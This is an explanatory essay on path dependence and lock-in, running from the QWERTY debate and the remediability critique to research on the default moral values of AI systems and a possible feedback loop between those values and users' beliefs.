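# Remediability and lock-in: from the QWERTY keyboard to the default values of AI systems

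## Network effects, standards and value defaults: the background

A standard is a shared way of doing something, such as using a particular keyboard layout, building railways to the same gauge or driving on a particular side of the road. People gain from following the same standard, so it can stay in use long after many of them have come to think another would serve them better. Since the 1980s, in a dispute that began with typewriters, economists have argued over whether something has gone wrong when everyone uses a standard that seems worse than an alternative, and whether anyone will fix it if so. The same questions now arise about the moral and political judgments that AI systems express, which people may absorb and feed back into later systems.

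### Driving on the wrong side

In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) illustrate the basic worry with a story about roads, though they doubt that many real markets work this way. Most people would mildly prefer to drive on the right, but they care far more about being on the same side as everyone else. One early driver happens to keep left, perhaps to get round a puddle. The next driver sees this and keeps left too because it looks safer, others follow, and before long the whole country drives on the left.

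Suppose a year of driving is worth 10 to a driver when everyone keeps right and 9 when everyone keeps left, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of other drivers who keep to the opposite side. If a share *x* of the other drivers keep right, then keeping right is worth 10*x* and keeping left is worth 9(1 − *x*). Keeping right is the better choice only when 10*x* is larger than 9(1 − *x*), which is when *x* is above 9/19, or about 47 percent. In a country where everyone keeps left, a lone driver who switches to the right gets 0 instead of 9. Each driver therefore sensibly keeps left and gets 9, although each would get 10 if everyone kept right.

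Economists call a situation like this an equilibrium because no one can do better by changing alone, given what everybody else is doing. All-left and all-right are both equilibria. There is a third at exactly 9/19, but one extra driver on either side is enough to upset it. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good. Everyone in it might gladly leave if the others left at the same time, and getting them to do so is a coordination problem. The outcome depends heavily on expectations. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a long survey of the economics, points out that a network people expect to succeed will tend to succeed for that very reason.

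The road example illustrates a network effect, the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish direct network effects from indirect ones. Speakers of a language gain directly when others learn it, because they have more people to talk to. Buyers in a market can gain indirectly when other buyers arrive, because more buyers attract more sellers. Roads have both effects: drivers who keep to the same side as others benefit directly because oncoming cars stay out of their lane, and indirectly because manufacturers build headlamps and bus doors for the side most of their customers use.

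Increasing returns, the broader term, means the tendency of an option to become more attractive as more people adopt it, whatever the reason. Network effects are one source. Another is learning, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes in his survey (Puffert, in *Path Dependence*). Manufacturers often make a product better and more cheaply as they make more of it. Textbook economics usually assumes the opposite, diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a page on that economist's work, gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. Builders take the good sites first, each further site costs more, and so hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. An early lead tends to fade under diminishing returns but to grow under increasing returns, so an option that gets ahead by luck may keep the market.

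Switching costs are what a user must spend, learn or give up to change from one option to another. Some fall on individuals, such as the effort of learning to look the other way before crossing the road when traffic changes sides. Others exist only because many people have already chosen. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" where early choices constrain later users.

Sweden took on the costs of changing a standard in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* gives an American highway official's account of the change. In a 1955 plebiscite, 83 percent of voters had chosen to stay on the left. Parliament voted to switch in 1963, by almost six to one, largely because of foreign traffic. The number of vehicles crossing the border was 1.5 million in 1955, and planners expected at least ten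 times as many by 1970. In most of the country, traffic stopped for five hours on a Sunday morning, then resumed on the right.

Delay had made the change more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million (about $120 million) by 1967. Inflation presumably explains some of the increase, but there was also far more to convert by then. Vehicles, chiefly buses and streetcars, accounted for over half the cost.

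The Swedish case fits the puddle story imperfectly. The state made the decision, not the drivers among themselves, and paid for the switch with a special tax on vehicles. Most Swedes did not want to change sides when first asked, but about two months after the switch, a poll found 57 percent in favour and 20 percent against. Baldwin wonders whether they had only accepted the inevitable. Either way, whether Swedes consider the change an improvement depends on when they are asked, and that difficulty is much worse with values.

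### What would count as a failure

The puddle matters because the process is path dependent, meaning that its long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) stresses in its definition that the decisive events can be remote in time and due to chance. A process without this property ends up in the same place whatever happens along the way, so anyone who knew people's tastes and the available technology could predict the result. Path dependence alone does not make an outcome good or bad. If the puddle had been on the other side of the road, chance would have produced the convention that most drivers wanted.

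Economists often start comparing two outcomes by asking whether moving from one to the other would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If switching sides cost nothing, moving from all-left to all-right in the example would qualify, since every driver would go from 9 to 10. With switching costs, the answer depends on their size. If the gain of 1 recurs every year and the interest rate is 5 percent, the future gains are worth 20 today. If switching costs each driver 15, everyone still comes out ahead. If it costs 25, everyone loses by switching, and the country is better off staying on the left, even though it would have chosen the right if it were starting fresh. Costs can also fall unevenly. A bus company that must rebuild its fleet could lose heavily while most motorists gain, and then the switch is a Pareto improvement only if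 those who gain compensate the company.

A market failure, in the usual sense, occurs when voluntary exchange leaves people in a state from which a Pareto improvement was possible. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as "possible". One can compare a country's road system with a world in which everybody had driven on the other side from the start, or with one that somebody could reach from here by paying to switch. The same system may be a market failure only under the first comparison.

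Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the argument its standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought the market had adopted too early and then could not get rid of. W. Brian Arthur developed the general theory of how small chance events can determine which technology prevails under increasing returns. Four leading journals rejected his first paper on it, from 1983, before the *Economic Journal* published it six years later. It became one of the most cited papers in the field, and the theory became popular in Silicon Valley.

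The main critics, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, accept that history has lasting effects on the economy. But they dispute that markets often leave people stuck with something worse when a better, affordable alternative is within reach, because whoever finds a way to move everyone to the alternative stands to profit. They use the same test of failure as Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how firms and contracts govern economic exchange. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, holds that people who denounce a path-dependent outcome must first show that someone could devise and carry out something better.

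The two camps also use "lock-in" differently, as Puffert notes. For David and Arthur, it means entering a stable state that a system will leave only after an outside shock. The state may be good or bad, and a bad one may have no remedy. For Liebowitz and Margolis, it means staying in an inferior state even though people know of a better one and could switch to it without great cost. A country that permanently drives on the left, and is content to do so, is locked in under the first definition but not the second.

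### From standards to values

An AI system's value default is the set of value judgments it expresses or acts on when nobody has instructed it otherwise. It resembles a standard, although nobody buys it as one. For example, a user might ask a chatbot, with no further instructions, whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. The system could answer yes, citing the patient's right to decide, answer no, citing the sanctity of life, or present both cases without giving an opinion.

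Anthropic asks for something close to that last response from its Claude models. Lawfare reports that the company's constitution for them, which describes the character and conduct it wants, prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions. A Claude model that follows it would explain the arguments over assisted dying without campaigning for a side. This is still a value default, because it treats the question as one on which reasonable people differ. A reader who thinks assisted dying is plainly a right, or plainly a killing, may not find that neutral. Lawfare places the constitution in the liberal tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for political principles that citizens with very different outlooks could share.

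Researchers can measure these defaults by giving models the same moral questions they give people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with the Americans, most of the models gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, loyalty and sanctity. The weights varied by company, and within each company the larger models differed more from the Americans' answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that most models are decisive about particular dilemmas and usually favour following the rule over breaking it. The paper suggests, as a likely cause, that training on human preferences penalises non-committal answers, which would make newer models firmer.

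Human values enter these systems at more than one stage. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, and the model picks up moral habits from it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the part human text plays in its training. According to research reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mostly on English text can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers then commonly adjust the model with human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The developer's own views also enter through written guidance like the constitution.

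AI systems also influence their users, who ask chatbots for advice and let them draft letters and essays. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects some evidence that this changes people's opinions. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. In a study by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would consider the second result good. Neither study examined whether the changed opinions went on to influence later models.

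The influence of people on models and of models on people could conceivably form a loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation, and learn the reinforced beliefs again in the next round of training. They ask, as an economist would, what equilibrium the process reaches. A value equilibrium is a state in which people's values and the AI systems trained on them sustain each other.

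Such a state might hold, as with the drivers, because no one gets far by changing alone. Suppose most users have come to see reticence about assisted dying as the decent response, partly because every assistant they have used is reticent. If a developer tries a more outspoken model, users rate it poorly, and training on those ratings makes it reticent again. A user who begins to want a firmer answer finds no assistant that gives one, and few friends who see the need. This doesn't make the shared value bad, since a society might keep a good value alive in exactly the same way. The possibility of such a loop also doesn't show that one exists, or that it would be strong enough to hold against everything else that changes people's minds.

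*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) traces discussion of value lock-in to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who had whole societies and advanced AI in mind. The paper applies the idea on a smaller scale, to an AI system that keeps one person's preferences artificially fixed while that person is using it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned with personal assistants that learn what a user valued in the past and keep drawing the user back to it. Qiu and colleagues study whole populations, and their formal model defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. This definition is closer to David's and Arthur's usage than to Liebowitz and Margolis's, since it doesn't require an affordable alternative to be available. But it is stricter about permanence than either usage, because David and Arthur allow that an outside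 shock could still end lock-in.

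## The argument that markets can settle on the wrong standard

David began his 1985 article by asking why computer keyboards still have the letter arrangement of a nineteenth-century typewriter, although nothing in the engineering of a computer requires it. He rejected the idea that people were clinging to custom, that manufacturers had conspired to suppress better designs, or that the state had imposed a layout. He wanted to explain how QWERTY could stay in place for a century when everyone in the keyboard market was free to choose. Arthur was working on the general version of the same problem, how to predict the winner when every competitor gets stronger as it gets bigger.

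### How QWERTY became the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. He and two friends applied for a patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the type in their machine tended to clash and jam when the typist struck them in quick succession. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter again, and because the machine printed on the underside of the paper, the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes worked on the machine's defects for six years at the urging of his financial backer, James Densmore. He started with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them by trial and error to reduce the clashes, arriving at a layout close to QWERTY.

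In March 1873 Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with the arms makers E. Remington and Sons, whose mechanics almost finished the layout within months. Among other changes, they put the R where the full stop had been, so the top row then contained every letter a salesman needed to type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, in front of a customer.

The typewriter sold badly at first. It cost $125, the economy was in a slump, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. His argument depends on this number being small, because a rival could still have overtaken a lead of that size.

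Many rival typewriters were available, and some had no typebars to clash. Thomas Edison had patented a print wheel in 1872, and Lucien Crandall put the type on a revolving sleeve in 1879. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer, both commercial successes, came with a keyboard their makers called the "Ideal". Its home row was DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. By the mid-1890s engineers had removed the original reason for QWERTY, but the industry converged on it in those same years. Between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, by then known as "the Universal", as an alternative to the Ideal.

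### David's three causes

David thinks touch typing made the difference. It arrived late in the 1880s, and its developers designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Typists who had hunted for keys with four fingers now memorised where the keys were. The typewriter became part of a larger system, which nobody had designed as a whole, that also included typists, employers and typing schools. David attributes the lock-in to three features of this system.

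Paul David calls one of the causes of QWERTY's lock-in technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit each other. A typewriter is of little use to an office that can't hire anyone trained on its keyboard, and the training is of little use to a typist if few offices have that machine. Firms owned the machines and typists owned the skill, so each had to guess what the other would do.

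Another factor is economies of scale, which here came more from the whole system of firms, typists and schools than from any factory. Each firm that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training a little more useful to typists, and each typist who took that training made a QWERTY machine a slightly better purchase for other firms. Much the same was true of typing schools. The cost of using a keyboard therefore fell as its share of the market grew, and competition tended to leave only one keyboard, which need not have been QWERTY.

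The remaining cause, quasi-irreversible investment, does more to explain why the Ideal keyboard gave way to QWERTY. A touch typist who had learned one layout could change to another only by retraining. Switching was becoming easier for manufacturers, because machines without typebars could take any keyboard. A company that sold Ideal machines could switch to QWERTY cheaply and gain access to all the typists who already knew it. Retraining typists cost more than changing the machines, so it was profitable to fit the machines to the typists, and David says it has been ever since.

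An employer could have broken the pattern by paying to retrain its own staff. David argues that this rarely happened because typing is a general skill, which workers take with them when they leave. Suppose retraining costs a firm $50 and makes a typist worth $100 more a year. If she leaves after three months, the firm has recovered only $25 of its $50, and the rest of the benefit goes elsewhere. David points out that the wartime US Navy, not a typical employer, was the one that tried retraining typists on a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932.

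However, a typist trained on a rare keyboard has a skill that few other firms can use, so her employer has less reason to fear that a competitor will hire her away. The firm still loses what it spent on her training if she leaves for another reason, and it must retrain her replacement. That makes retraining less attractive, but a large firm with a stable staff should still have found it worthwhile if the gain in speed was big enough.

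### Drawing balls from an urn

David simplifies the market to show how a slim early lead could decide which keyboard becomes the standard. Firms choose keyboards based only on which typists they can hire. Typists differ in which layout they would like to learn, but they also consider which machines offices own. They choose their training one at a time, in random order, and each choice of QWERTY makes the next typist more likely to choose it too.

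Probability theorists have a standard model for such processes, the Polya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and one blue, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. If the second ball had been blue, the urn would hold two of each and the odds would be even again.

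As the draws go on, the proportion of red settles down, because one more ball barely changes an urn that holds thousands. Where it settles depends mostly on the first few draws. With this starting urn, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Early luck has a permanent effect, but both colours usually still make up a substantial share of the urn.

One colour can take over only if the majority colour's chance of being added is greater than its share of the urn. A generalized Polya urn allows this by making the chance of adding a red ball some other function of red's share. For example, the odds of adding red could be the square of the ratio of red to blue. With two reds and one blue, the odds on red are then 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, compared with 67 percent in the simple urn. With three reds and one blue they are 9 to 1, and with four and one they are 16 to 1.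 Under this rule, if the first draw is red, there is about a 54 percent chance that blue never comes up again, whereas in the simple urn blue is certain to reappear eventually.

David relies on a theorem by Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. The theorem shows that if the increasing returns are unbounded, the share of one colour tends to 100 percent with probability one. Nobody can say before the first draw which colour it will be, so a monopoly is predictable but the winner is not.

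Unlike the urn model, David's market contains people, who may also act on what they expect to happen. A typist who expects QWERTY to win will learn QWERTY, and if enough typists and firms share that expectation, QWERTY will win. David therefore thinks QWERTY's association with Remington, though it gave only a very slender lead, "may well have been quite sufficient" to settle the contest. He did not measure whether returns in the market for typists were strong enough for the theorem to apply. If the advantage of popularity had levelled off early, two keyboards could have kept sharing the market.

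### Arthur's payoff table

The urn has no place for quality, since neither colour is better than the other. Arthur used a small table, which Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce from his 1989 article, to show how people who choose sensibly can end up with the worse of two technologies. Some of its columns are:

| Number of previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
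| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 34 |

Technology A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. When each has 30 adopters, both are worth 13, and B is better if each has more than that. With 100 adopters, B would be worth 34 and A only 20.

The first person to arrive picks A because it offers a payoff of 10 and B offers 4. The eleventh finds ten users of A and none of B, so the payoffs are 11 and 4. For the thirty-first, they are 13 and 4. B would also offer 13 if it had 30 users, but it has none. After 100 adoptions, the payoffs are 20 and 4, and the next arrival picks A too. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to take B, but persuading this one would take more than 16.

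How much the group loses depends on what happens to the payoffs of people who have already adopted. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish two readings of the table. If all users of a technology share the same payoff, as users of a telephone network more or less do, B is better for a group of more than 30. If each person keeps the payoff available on the day of adoption, the early users of B are stuck with low payoffs, and B needs a larger group to make up for them. Liebowitz and Margolis put this threshold at 50. Adding up the payoffs one adopter at a time, assuming they grow steadily between the columns, gives about 60. By the same calculation, the totals for a group of 100 are 1,495 with A and 1,885 with B.

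On this second reading, B is not better for everyone. The first 30 adopters would each get less from B than from A, so the later adopters, who haven't arrived yet, would have to compensate them. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owned B could pay this compensation and recover the money later, and that newcomers who could foresee the whole table might choose B unprompted.

The table has another limitation, which Arthur acknowledged. It illustrates a bad outcome without path dependence, because A wins whatever order people arrive in and accidents of history play no part.

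### Letting chance decide

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) presents a model of adoption in which chance plays a part. Half the adopters, called R-agents, have a natural preference for technology A, and the other half, called S-agents, for technology B. Both kinds also value a technology more when more people have already adopted it. They arrive one at a time in an order that an observer can't predict, and each chooses only once, based on present payoffs.

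Suppose R-agents value technology A at 10 and B at 8, S-agents value A at 8 and B at 10, and each previous adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for both kinds of agent. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, each agent picks their own favourite. A's lead over B then moves like a running count of heads minus tails, rising by one when an R-agent arrives and falling by one when an S-agent does. Once A is five adopters ahead, its lead adds 2.5 to its relative value for an S-agent, which outweighs their natural preference of 2 for B. From then on S-agents choose A too, and B never gains another adopter. If B gets five ahead first, the same thing happens in reverse.

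A gap that wanders at random will eventually hit one of these limits, and with these numbers it takes 25 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if A gets three ahead, its chance is already 80 percent. The observer may know everyone's tastes and every payoff and still be unable to name the winner, because that depends on who happened to arrive first. Arthur calls such things "historical small events", meaning events too fine for the observer's model to capture. They needn't be random in any deeper sense, and people may have had good reasons for arriving when they did.

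In this example, the total payoff is the same whichever technology wins, since half the adopters lose 2 each either way. That changes if S-agents value A at 6 instead of 8 and gain 1 instead of 0.5 from each previous adopter. Their preference for B and the benefit they get from each previous adopter have both doubled, so they still switch to A when it gets five ahead, and A still wins half the time. But when A wins, settling on B instead would have left each S-agent better off by 4 and each R-agent worse off by only 2.

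Arthur compares this with a market under diminishing returns, where R-agents start to choose B whenever A gets well ahead. The shares drift back towards half and half regardless of the first few choices, and a small tax or subsidy can still change what people choose later. With increasing returns, a small subsidy has no effect once the market has settled. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur's paper with showing that the belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

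If a technology improves because people use it, its superiority today is poor evidence that it was superior when it won. Arthur's example is the car engine. Petrol seems to have pulled ahead of steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs appeared that were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Petrol engines then got decades of development that steam engines did not. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. He thought steam might have been the better choice with equal development, which can no longer be tested, but he also advised caution about engineering claims of this kind.

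### What David means by lock-in

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, later restated the theory in more general terms, partly because he thought the critics had misunderstood it. He starts by distinguishing ergodic from non-ergodic processes. An ergodic process can get from any state to any other, directly or in steps, and in the long run the probability of finding it in a given state is the same wherever it began. For example, if a blue ball is added to an urn after every red draw, and a red ball after every blue draw, the contents approach half red and half blue, even if the first several draws are all red.

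A non-ergodic process never becomes independent of its past, usually because it has two or more states, or groups of states, that it can enter but never leave. Arthur's market has two such states, one in which all further adoptions go to A and one in which they all go to B. David formally defines a path-dependent process as one whose long-run probabilities change as a consequence of its own history.

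David defines lock-in as the moment when such a system enters a basin of attraction. In the study of dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is the set of positions from which a system will move to the same stable resting point, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same river. In the driving example, every share of right-hand drivers below 9/19 is in the basin of all-left. An outside shock may free a system by pushing it out of the basin or by changing the basins themselves. David's example of the second is the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s, which undermined the way the United States regulated its telephone industry and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

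On this account, historical accidents determine which standard a market settles on, but they don't make that standard hard to leave. Typists' investment in their skills kept QWERTY in place, and it would have kept the Ideal keyboard in place just as firmly if that had got ahead instead. An accident in this sense doesn't require anyone to have behaved foolishly. Remington's engineers were solving the problem in front of them, and David thinks they had no idea that touch-typing manuals would one day exist.

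David also separates the reasons a market enters a bad state from the reasons it stays there. The typists of the 1930s had a stake in which keyboard won in the 1890s, but they were not yet in the market and could not make offers to influence the outcome. By the 1930s they could, but large numbers of typists, firms and schools would have had to move together, and none of them could be sure what the rest would do.

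As David defines it, lock-in may be good, neutral or bad. Arthur's table can illustrate a good case. If one large buyer had taken 21 units of technology B at the outset, the next adopter's payoff would have been 10.3 from B and 10 from A. Everyone afterwards would have chosen B, and the market would have locked in to the technology that is better for a large group, through the same mechanism that otherwise keeps it out.

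As a neutral case, Arthur mentions the anticlockwise clock in Florence cathedral, whose face Paolo Uccello painted in 1443. Clocks of that sort disappeared after about 1550, and it is hard to see how anyone is worse off. David goes further, pointing to economic models in which people trade before prices have settled. The order of the trades affects who ends up with what, but under textbook conditions every possible result is Pareto optimal, so the process is path dependent without any market failure.

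### The separate claim that QWERTY was wrong

In 1985 David had made a stronger claim about keyboards, that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system" and that decentralized decisions had since been enough to keep it there. The theory of lock-in does not imply this claim, which needs evidence that another keyboard was better, and by how much.

David cited the Dvorak layout as evidence. He reported that its users had long held most of the world's speed-typing records, that Apple advertised it as 20 to 40 percent faster, and that Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retrained typists repaid the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the Navy experiments and the size of any advantage.

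Even if the Navy figures are right, they bear on only half of David's sentence. Dvorak and Dealey patented their layout in 1932, about forty years after the industry had standardized on QWERTY. A faster Dvorak keyboard could show that the market later kept an inferior layout, but not that manufacturers in the 1890s passed over a better one that was on sale. That claim depends on how QWERTY compares with the Ideal, and David's only evidence for the Ideal is the share of English words that its home row can spell. This is a reason to expect an advantage, but he reports no trial in which typists trained on the Ideal outpaced typists trained on QWERTY.

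QWERTY may also have been a sensible choice when Sholes made it. Arthur remarks that the most common real case fits none of his models: people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, too much depends on the technology to replace it. A layout that reduced jamming was useful in 1873, when typebars jammed and nobody touch-typed.

David warned at the start of his article that the story was only an illustration, and that how much of the economy works this way was an open empirical question. If careful tests found that people type equally fast on every layout, he would have to withdraw the word "wrong", but his account of how a few thousand machines and a new way of typing settled the design of the keyboard could still be correct.

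## The remediability critique: when an inferior outcome counts as a failure

In a 1995 article, and again in 1998, Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path-dependent outcomes by whether anyone could have done better, and argued that markets seldom produce avoidable inferior outcomes. Suppose a careful trial found that people type 5 percent faster on the Dvorak layout than on QWERTY. By their standard, this would not be enough to show that David was right and that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. They would also ask how much it would cost to retrain the typists, whether anyone knew about the 5 percent while the choice was still open, and, if switching is worth the cost, why nobody has made money by arranging it.

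### Three degrees of path dependence

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life. They lose nothing by this if the left suits them as well as the right.

Ordinary durable equipment belongs in the same class. Suppose the running cost of making a part is 8 on an old machine and 5 on a new one. Buying the new machine would add 4 to the cost of each part, bringing the total to 9. An engineer may call the old machine inferior, but the firm may still keep it for years because replacing it would waste money.

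Second-degree path dependence covers choices that turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate it with an imaginary version of the contest between VHS and Beta, two incompatible home videocassette formats of the 1970s. Buyers settle on VHS when it looks at least as good as Beta, but Beta later improves so much that it would have been the better choice. They may regret their purchase, but it was sensible given what they knew. Second-degree path dependence also includes cases where experience has revealed a better arrangement, but changing the institutions that stand in its way would cost too much.

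In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inferior and somebody could have avoided it, or could still correct it, at a worthwhile cost. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with two stories about Beta and VHS, though they think the real contest went differently. In the first, most video buyers prefer Beta from the start, and each buys VHS only because they don't know how many others feel the same way. In the second, everyone agrees today that changing to Beta would be worth more than it cost, but they stay with VHS because everyone else has it.

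They also give a more formal version. A choice is path efficient if no alternative would have brought a larger total of net benefits, discounted to the time of the choice. It is *ex ante* path efficient if no alternative known at the time was expected to bring a larger total. The hair parting meets both conditions, while the choice of buyers who could not foresee Beta's improvement meets only the *ex ante* one. A choice that shows third-degree path dependence meets neither, because somebody knew of a better option and people chose the worse one anyway.

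An inferior outcome counts as a failure if people missed a chance to avoid it in the past. If typewriter makers in the 1890s knowingly passed over a better layout that was worth adopting, that was a failure, even if correcting it today would cost more than the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis add in their 1998 article that such a missed chance is of no use to policymakers.

The benefits in these definitions are totals. A change counts as an improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the winners don't compensate the losers. This is an easier condition to meet than a Pareto improvement. In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely appreciative review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, Lewin (2001) points out that adding up gains and losses requires an extra value judgement, that it doesn't matter who gets what. He thinks the judgement is reasonable for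 keyboards, since few people would let the devotees of an inferior layout block a better one. The judgement is harder to accept when the losers lose something they care about deeply.

Whether a case is second-degree or third-degree often depends on what people knew, which depends partly on what they chose to investigate. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss Arthur's argument about steam cars as applied to electric cars, and set it aside as "hypothetical path dependence". Nobody can say what engineers would know today if they had spent the twentieth century working on batteries, so no evidence could confirm or refute the claim.

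Liebowitz and Margolis class the lock-in in a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan as third-degree, since in principle someone could have avoided it. Adopters in the model try technologies of unknown merit, and later adopters learn from each trial. A planner who counted the value of those lessons might try a neglected technology that no private adopter would. Ignorance therefore seems to excuse a bad outcome only if it was not worth anyone's while to find out more. Decades later, that is much harder to establish than what people actually knew.

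The law professor Mark Roe proposed a similar classification. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise it, path dependence is weak when the chosen path is as good as some alternatives, semi-strong when it is not the best but not worth fixing, and strong when it is highly inefficient and people are unable to correct it. The weak class corresponds closely to first-degree path dependence, but the other two match less well. Roe's semi-strong class depends on whether a correction is worth making now, while second-degree path dependence depends mainly on what people knew when they chose the path. His strong class contains errors that people can't correct, whereas a third-degree error must be one that they can correct, or once could have.

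Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, also gives history a larger role than Liebowitz and Margolis do. He accepts that competition eliminates very inefficient institutions, but thinks that which of the others survive depends partly on accidents and on old problems that may no longer matter. The two positions are compatible as long as the amount of inefficiency that can survive competition is left unspecified.

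### Comparing real alternatives

The test behind third-degree path dependence is older than the dispute about keyboards. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) attacked what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, in which an economist compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds that it falls short, and concludes that the government should step in. Demsetz wanted economists to compare existing arrangements with other real ones, which he called the comparative institution approach.

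Demsetz was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that even a perfectly competitive market would invest too little in invention. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* describes the exchange. Demsetz objected that Arrow had found a gap between the market and an ideal without showing that any actual government would come closer to that ideal. A government agency that pays for research must choose which projects to back, often with poor information and under political pressure.

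According to Demsetz, people who take the nirvana approach are prone to three fallacies. They assume that the grass is greener under some other arrangement, they expect a free lunch, and they imagine that people could be different. For example, a critic of QWERTY might assume that a standards agency would have picked the Dvorak layout, ignore the cost of retraining, and suppose that typists would give up a familiar skill as soon as someone showed them the figures.

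Demsetz accepted that an economist may use an ideal as a measuring stick, as long as they measure every practical alternative against it and choose the one that falls least short (quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). McGinnis and Stippich (2024) apply Demsetz's objection to antitrust law, arguing that the market, though far from perfect, may do better than the remedies available to courts.

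Williamson turned Demsetz's objection into a rule, which he called remediableness. An existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless someone can describe a better one that is feasible and put it into effect with an expected net gain. He focused mainly on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and enforcing agreements. Ronald Coase had shown in 1960 that if these costs were zero, people would bargain their way out of any inefficient situation. Coase argued that the real world is nothing like this, and that economists should study it as it is.

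In Williamson's view, economists had applied this lesson only to markets. They counted transaction costs there, and so found many market failures, but then proposed public remedies as if governments had no such costs. His rule applies to both markets and governments. Nobody may assume zero transaction costs for a firm, an agency or a charity, and any comparison must include the cost of moving from the old arrangement to the new one.

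Williamson allows a critic to rebut the presumption of efficiency by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair. Factories that are already paid for may be a good reason to delay replacing an old technology. But if the technology survives because its owner drove out competitors with predatory tactics, Williamson does not think the cost of overcoming that obstacle should protect it. He treats political obstacles the same way, so an arrangement with unfairly discriminatory origins also loses the presumption. The rule therefore contains a moral judgement, although its advocates often present it as a matter of costs and benefits alone.

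Liebowitz and Margolis adopt the presumption and say openly that it shifts the burden of proof. They think a model showing that a market could fail is not evidence that a particular market has failed, and that anyone who alleges a failure should be able to name the alternative and show that it would have been worth its cost. They do not claim that the world is as good as it could be. Their burden of proof is a sensible rule for deciding when a government should act, but it is a poor guide to how common failures are, because a failure may exist even if nobody has documented it.

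### The argument premise by premise

The claim that avoidable failures are rare needs more than a definition. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument for it has four premises:

1. An outcome is a failure only if people could replace it with something better for less than the improvement is worth, counting every cost of getting there.
2. If such a change is available, the people who would gain from it would together be willing to pay more than it costs.
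3. Anyone who finds a way to bring the change about, and to collect enough of that money, will make a profit.
4. People look for profits of this kind and usually find a way to take them.

A failure can therefore persist only where the gain exceeds the cost but nobody can capture enough of the gain to make the change worth arranging. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such cases to be unusual, particularly when the stakes are high, because a large gain gives people a reason to invent new kinds of contract or business to capture it.

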